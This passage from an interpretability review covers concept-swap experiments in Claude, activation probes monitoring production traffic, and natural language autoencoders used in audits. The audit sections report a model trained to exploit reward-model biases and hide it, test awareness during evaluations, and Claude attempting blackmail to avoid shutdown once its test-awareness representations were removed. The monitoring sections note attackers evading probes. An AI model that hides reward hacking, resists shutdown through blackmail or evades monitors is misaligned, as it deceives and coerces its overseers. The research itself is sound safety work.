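Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about selected people and things from Wikipedia. Llama's accuracy on questions about them rose from 11% to 55%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060. Its margin fell slightly on questions about subjects left out of the training. Gemma showed a similar pattern, but Qwen's margin rose by 0.018 on the trained subjects and by 0.016 on the others. Most of Qwen's increase may therefore have come from the training in general and not from the new facts.

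The margin also doesn't identify a mechanism. An answer may be fragile because the model has little knowledge of the subject, or because another answer is already almost as likely. Comparing the margin with the push needed along random directions would help show whether the chosen word matters.

### When a confidence score is enough

A confidence score is often enough for deciding which answers to check first. It needs little or no training, and it works best when the answers are short and the inputs resemble those it has already been tested on. Sometimes it also works about as well on different inputs. When Campos and colleagues predicted whether Qwen's programs worked, the AUROC of confidence fell only from 0.759 to 0.755 in a new programming language. The causal methods scored higher, at about 0.81, but they required labelled programs and several hours of computing for each layer.

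A causal method is more attractive when confidence has failed to separate right from wrong answers on the inputs of interest, or when wrong answers are too rare to train a probe. It can also help locate an error. For example, entropy may show that a model is unsure about a sum in Italian, while low loading suggests that the model isn't using the neurons it relies on for the same sum in digits.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from the pattern of connections between a model's features. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the addition. The classifier flagged this step as wrong, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model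 added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer.

This was one of only a few worked examples, but it connects a predicted error to an intervention that corrected that error. The classifier was specific to its task. Its AUROC was 0.92 on artificial arithmetic, but only 0.57 when Zhao and colleagues trained it on arithmetic and tested it on school word problems. A score based on the model's output reached 0.63 on the word problems.

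Researchers also need to check that a prediction isn't true by construction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a circuit's preference between the right answer and a wrong one to predict the full model's errors, with a median AUROC of 0.894. But the test defines errors by the full model's own preference, so that preference would score 1. The result shows that the circuit imitates the model well, but someone without the answer key couldn't use the circuit's preference to find errors.

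Researchers chose or constructed all the input changes in these studies. Campos and colleagues' practical programming tasks came closer to ordinary use, and the causal methods failed on them after training on puzzles. Users' requests can differ from test prompts in topic, length, difficulty and missing information all at once, and the right algorithm may change with them.

The share of wrong answers will usually differ between the test set and real use as well. The model answered 91% of the lira questions correctly, but half of the answers in the test set were wrong. Suppose a warning system catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones. Among 1,000 lira questions, it would catch 72 of the 90 errors and raise 182 false alarms, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. A trial on real requests should keep the natural share of errors and report what share of warnings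 are correct for both the causal score and plain confidence.

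## Test unspoken reasoning steps inside production models

Changing a model's activations requires access to its weights, so most of the studies described so far used open models. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer can run these experiments. Anthropic's researchers have run them to look for reasoning steps that Claude performs but doesn't write down. They used a method called circuit tracing in 2025 and one that takes fewer resources, the Jacobian lens, in 2026.

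### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a replacement model. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLP blocks from a large dictionary of learned features. For each prompt, they replaced the MLP blocks with these features, kept the attention weights Claude had computed on that prompt, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Because the attention weights were fixed, they could calculate one feature's direct influence on another by simple multiplication and draw these influences as an attribution graph from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token.

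The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas contributing to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, Claude's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Circuit tracing could therefore show that Claude sometimes uses an unspoken intermediate step. But each graph covers a single prompt, and only about a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, so the method was poorly suited to measuring how often this happens.

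### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a method that needs no dictionary. For every token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

To find these directions, they ran the model on a text and calculated how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final residual stream at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The matrix of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

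$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

On a single text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say "spider" with whatever that text uses the concept for. Averaging over many unrelated texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

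$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives an older method, the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents words in the same way the final layer does. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

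A third method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer from the early layers on. On two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step also changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions, measured by KL divergence.

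The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of lens directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" more narrowly, as the activations that a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The part of an activation inside the J-space is the closest such combination, and it accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. The lists of words are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and show only the next token in the last few, so the search for intermediates focuses on the layers between.

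The lens is built from the average causal effects of very small changes. These averages don't show that Claude uses "spider" to reach "8" on a particular prompt. Showing that requires an intervention.

### Swapping two concepts

Let $v_s$ be the lens direction for "spider" and $v_a$ the direction for "ant". The swap measures how much of each direction the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts:

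$$V = [\,v_s \;\; v_a\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens directions overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that both directions have length one and a dot product of 0.6, and the activation contains 3.0 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". Simple projections would give 3.3 and 2.3, greatly overstating "ant". The pseudoinverse recovers 3.0 and 0.5, and the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3.0. The swap doesn't change anything at right angles to both directions, which should leave the request for a number of legs intact.

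Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, and it changed Claude's answer to the spider prompt from "8" to "6".

They then tested 50 two-hop factual prompts, replacing each prompt's intermediate with a random one of the same kind. A swap succeeded if the model's most likely answer became the one that fit the new intermediate. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance.

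The method also worked on a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before Claude had begun the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". This changed the word before the rhyme as well, which would be hard to explain if the swap only made Claude more likely to say "light".

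### Checking for a smuggled answer

The swap might work only because the lens direction for "spider" also contains some of "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates or the answers, starting at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only because its direction contained part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Among successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. This is good evidence that Claude represents the animal before it works out the number of legs.

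Changing the lens directions might also change the answer even if the model represents the intermediate somewhere else. To check, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 two-hop prompts.

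| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the intermediate's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space produced most of the effect. The remainder seems to act mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, since preventing this removed most of the remainder's effect (last row).

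However, holding the lens coordinates at their original values also keeps the original concept in place. If the remainder indicates France while the J-space still indicates China, the model gets conflicting information. The 6% result is evidence that the remainder can rarely override the J-space, but not that the remainder would be useless if the J-space contained neither country. Repeating the test with both countries removed from the J-space would help determine whether the remainder is useful on its own.

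### Several hidden steps in one calculation

A two-hop question has one hidden step, but "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. To check these depths without the lens, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for two values of an intermediate and added it at one layer at a time. Changing each of the three numbers altered the answer at about the depth where the lens showed that number.

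They also swapped concepts on this calculation in Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| "Doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 7 becomes another number | A different final sum | More likely, but not the top answer |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | A different first sum | Essentially no effect |

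The first two rows are some of the best evidence in the study. Swapping in the same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced, so later layers must have been calculating with it. If the swap had only made Claude more likely to say "63" or some related number, the two results should have been similar.

The last row suggests that the lens can miss steps in a model's reasoning. When Claude added 4 and 17, only the sum appeared in the J-space, so the addition itself seems to have happened outside it. The researchers also drew an attribution graph with lens directions as its nodes, and most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activations that the lens directions didn't capture.

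### When swaps fail

If several parts of a model use the same representation, replacing it once should change the answers to many questions. Replacing Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic argues that if Claude had a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

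A larger test gave mixed results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 12 swaps per question. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 swaps. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101, but stronger swaps are also more likely to produce unnatural activations.

Most of the successful swaps involved countries. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, compared with 34 of 96 for months and animals combined and none of the 48 for number words. The overall results are much worse than the France example suggests. When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the original word's answer, though the answer predicted for the swap often appeared lower in the ranking.

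Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the lens. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of a number doesn't match the lens direction for the number's name. The swaps of 21 and 42 worked, so swaps don't fail for all numbers. Failures may be more common for numbers stated in the prompt than for numbers the model has calculated. That would also fit the results for 4, 17 and 7, but nobody has tested it directly.

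The lens also has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. When a question depended on photosynthesis, the best it could show was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried an alternative, the template lens, with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word but stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and calculated

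$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The resulting direction distinguishes passages leading up to $w$ from the others. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

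Across 112 swaps, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well on words of any length. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. This is a serious drawback here, because the point at which an intermediate step appears is part of the evidence that the model uses it.

### A language that Claude represents but doesn't always use

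Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task using passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped the model's internal representation of the language's name for another's at the tokens of the question. The table shows the results of swapping "Spanish" for "French" with a Spanish passage.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
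| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, when it does | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. The swap almost always changed the answer when Claude had to name the language or work something out from it, but had little effect when Claude continued the passage or looked for a change of language.

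A probe can detect information that a model never uses, as the erasure experiments on BERT suggested. With the Spanish passage, the same representation controls the answer in one task and hardly matters in another, so a successful intervention on one task can't establish that the model uses the representation whenever a probe can read it. The "inputs" part of a causal claim therefore has to include the task.

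The experiment shows that Claude doesn't need the name "Spanish" in the J-space to keep writing Spanish, but the name may still contribute to the continuation. The researchers changed only the question, so Claude could still see a page of Spanish text and copy its language from there. If either source of information is enough, changing one will have no effect, like noising one input of an OR circuit.

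A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines, but this is weaker evidence than the Spanish result because a swap changes almost nothing when the lens contains almost no trace of either number.

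The role of a representation can also vary between layers. In another test, each of 63 items hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it. Claude had to name either that concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's lens direction from the late layers made Claude less likely to say the word in both tasks. When the direction was removed from earlier layers, Claude could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when it had to name something else. Claude apparently needs the earlier representation to avoid giving the obvious answer. A researcher who tested only whether Claude could name the hinted concept would have concluded that the earlier representation was unused.

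### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just prevent Claude from saying its answer. Removing directions over the wide range reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

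The effect varied across a wider set of 14 tasks, which included the two-hop questions and several standard benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, judging sentiment and grammar, and extracting answers from a passage. It did worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5 on summaries, analogies, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers and trivia questions. On school maths problems, it did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately.

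The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But in the unaffected tasks, Claude can choose the answer from a few options or copy it from the prompt, while in most of the others it has to produce words that aren't given. The ablation also badly hurt performance on trivia questions, which often require only a single fact. The exemption for likely next tokens may not protect words that Claude will need a little later, so the ablation could make it harder to find words as well as to reason. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because writing out the working also involves producing new numbers.

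### Tests on an open model

Anthropic published invited responses from three groups of outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia after receiving a draft. They used the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and calculated its lens from 25 texts. They measured a swap's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer.

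| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing the item that the model says it has in mind | A weak effect in the expected direction |
| Finding and swapping intermediates across languages | Replicated |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda considers the existence of a shared space for intermediate results well established and says the replication confirmed the study's core claims. For two-hop reasoning, though, the Qwen results are much weaker than Claude's, and Nanda describes a simpler mechanism that could produce them. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one that means "capital city". A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then work out "something French" and "a capital city"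 at the same time and add them, without first identifying the country. Swapping out the direction for "France" would change the answer even though the model never took the two steps in order.

The timing test is evidence against this explanation in Claude, because the intermediate swap did better than the answer swap in the middle layers, but in Qwen the answer swap did better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and had too many closely related pairs, like France and Paris. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic might also have occurred because Qwen is a weaker model or because the replication had mistakes. These explanations are reasonable but still need to be tested with harder questions. Until then, the case for ordered, unspoken steps in the J-space depends mainly on Anthropic's own experiments on Claude.

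Further tests should be practical because a lens takes little text or computing time to build. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from only ten texts outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens. Nanda's team built one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four texts and eight GPUs, although they didn't check it closely.

They also found that, in Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" tended to appear in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. The original study had not reported this. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing them had little effect. The team tested steering on only two prompts of each type, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them, so the result is preliminary.

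### One workspace or a collection of useful directions

"Global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised parts of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues offer structural evidence for something similar in Claude. They found that MLP blocks amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and that some attention heads seem to specialise in copying lens directions between token positions.

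In their part of the commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system with shared rules for what enters it and what happens next. The lens selects directions for their influence on future words, so their large influence inside the model isn't surprising. Different groups of directions could still work through separate mechanisms.

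This matters for claims about what a model isn't doing, such as that an applicant's gender has no effect on a loan decision. Finding no trace of gender in the lens would prove this only if all reasoning about gender had to pass through the J-space. Nobody has shown that it does, and the hidden addition of 4 and 17 is a counterexample for arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan, and they can't predict which tasks will use it.

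### From curated prompts to real use

The experiments tested production models on artificial inputs. Each of the 50 two-hop prompts has one known intermediate that is a single token, and the unmodified model answers nearly all of them correctly. The 70% is therefore how often a swap works on questions chosen to need an intermediate, not an estimate of how often Claude uses unspoken intermediates in everyday use.

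Part of the ablation study used more ordinary text, in the form of documents like those used for training. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions, most of Claude's next-token predictions changed much less than on two-hop questions. In the published examples, the predictions that changed depended on something Claude had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. The altered model wrote a fluent but more generic continuation. This suggests that the J-space matters on natural text too, at least sometimes. However, the researchers chose the examples, and removing ten directions at once can't show which of them carried the inference.

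The two-hop prompts also require an immediate answer, while people often let a model write out its reasoning first. The maths results suggest that Claude relies less on the J-space when it can do this. A concept that drives a one-word answer may therefore matter less in a long reply to a similar question, or may affect only the first few sentences. Swaps during long replies would show which is true, but the researchers would have to judge whole answers instead of checking a single token.

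The swaps also don't explain Claude's mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept's strength in the lens predicts whether a swap will work, but that doesn't show that it also predicts whether Claude's answer will be right. They could test this on harder two-hop questions that Claude sometimes gets wrong, by checking whether the correct intermediate is usually missing before wrong answers and whether adding it corrects them.

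## Use verified representations in audits and monitoring

Developers already read the internals of production models to block dangerous requests and investigate misbehaviour. These two uses require different evidence. A monitor that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks can rely on a pattern the model never uses, as long as it still distinguishes those requests from harmless ones in live traffic. Someone who wants to explain why a model lied, or stop it from lying again, has to find what caused the lie.

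Causal evidence could still make a monitor more robust. Attackers can reword a request until the signal the monitor detects disappears, but if the model needs that signal to give harmful help, they should also stop getting that help. The published arguments for the production probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely on error rates rather than causal evidence.

### Probes on production traffic

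*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets.

The harmless training examples included ordinary traffic with personal details removed and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The attacks were short requests labelled by security experts and artificial conversations that turned malicious over several turns. To save computing time, the researchers left very long prompts out of the training data, but they tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

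The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify each request. The linear probe averages a score over all tokens, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The researchers selected the windowed probe for further tests.

| Input | Error | Linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
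| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
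| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts, because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt. The windowed probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

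$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Taking the maximum score instead can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly. One variant that used the highest single-token scores caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much.

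The windowed probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. False alarms are also a problem because attacks are rare in live traffic. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor with the windowed probe's error rates on short requests would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

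*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real traffic for a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes its reply and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

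The researchers ran the system on production traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a trial that didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. False alarms can't have exceeded that 0.05%, which also includes any correct refusals.

The trial doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The evidence on misses comes from people Anthropic recruited to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

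Cunningham and colleagues developed the method on Claude Sonnet 4, training a probe on artificial exchanges labeled by another classifier. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let a probe refuse requests by itself. But its errors overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' errors did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier improved detection.

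### Natural language autoencoders

Auditors often start without a specific property to probe for, because nobody yet knows why the model behaved as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for such cases, which translates activations into text.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's vector and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

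$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

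where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

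False details are a more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Such a detail can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Deleting true statements damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a truer description. The clearest evidence is that reconstruction improved during training while the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

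The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Some of its habits come from its initial training, without which it produced nonsense. That training used summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

Statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could check only statements about the input text, because nobody has a reference for checking statements about the model's reasoning. A verbaliser with a consistent bias could also repeat the same mistake at every token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends confirming findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

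### Independent checks in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

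Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. They suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples strongly support their suspicion because the training data are independent of the verbaliser. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

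In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

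A description can also be the starting point for an intervention. The researchers edit the text, reconstruct an activation from each version, and push the original activation along the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

They tested this on a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering at a single token of the system prompt, made odd answers more common than random steering did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just making certain digits more likely.

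A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time. The reward behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. These experiments show that some descriptions identify information that plays a causal role, but each new description needs its own test.

### An auditing benchmark

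To measure whether the method helps an investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which earlier researchers had planted a motivation. The model's training included documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

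The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, use an autoencoder, sparse autoencoder features or a search of the training data. To succeed, its report had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list odd behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

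Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented paper, but its two halves started as copies of the altered model, which had already learned the paper's contents.

The improvement is large, but most investigations still failed, so failing to find a hidden motivation is weak evidence that there isn't one. The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented paper, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

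*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also found traces of this motivation with the Jacobian lens. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the altered model's replies, even on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there in a version without the planted motivation. This could be a quick screening test, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which words to look for and might not have a clean version to compare it with.

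### Removing signs that the model suspects a test

An audit can give false reassurance if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. To check Opus 4.6 for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and looked for any whose description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding actions and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In the destructive coding test, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

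These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they aren't estimates of how often Claude believes it is being tested. Checking more than 50 tokens would probably raise them. The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and it generally fell when they made prompts more realistic.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such awareness affects behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a simulated workplace, the model was given information that an executive planned to shut it down, along with compromising information about him. They removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the middle layers at every token.

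| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The result suggests that recognising the test helped prevent blackmail, which is consistent with the steering experiment in Anthropic's audit of the same model. Other factors also helped prevent it, since the altered model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show how much of the change came from disrupting the model in general.

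The 7% does not estimate how often Claude would attempt blackmail in real use, because all the runs came from six prompts designed to tempt the model, and few users would create such a situation. The altered model also read text full of clues that the scenario was artificial, but lacked the representations it normally uses for those clues. A model in a real office would see no such clues and would have its representations intact. The experiment can show that a test's reassuring result depended partly on test awareness, but estimating behaviour in real use would require realistic scenarios and evidence from deployment.

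### Counterfactual reflection training

A repair needs causal evidence that it changes behaviour and that it does so in the intended way. Gurnee and colleagues tested a method based on the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If this is right, training a model to talk about honesty when interrupted might make it more honest even without interruptions.

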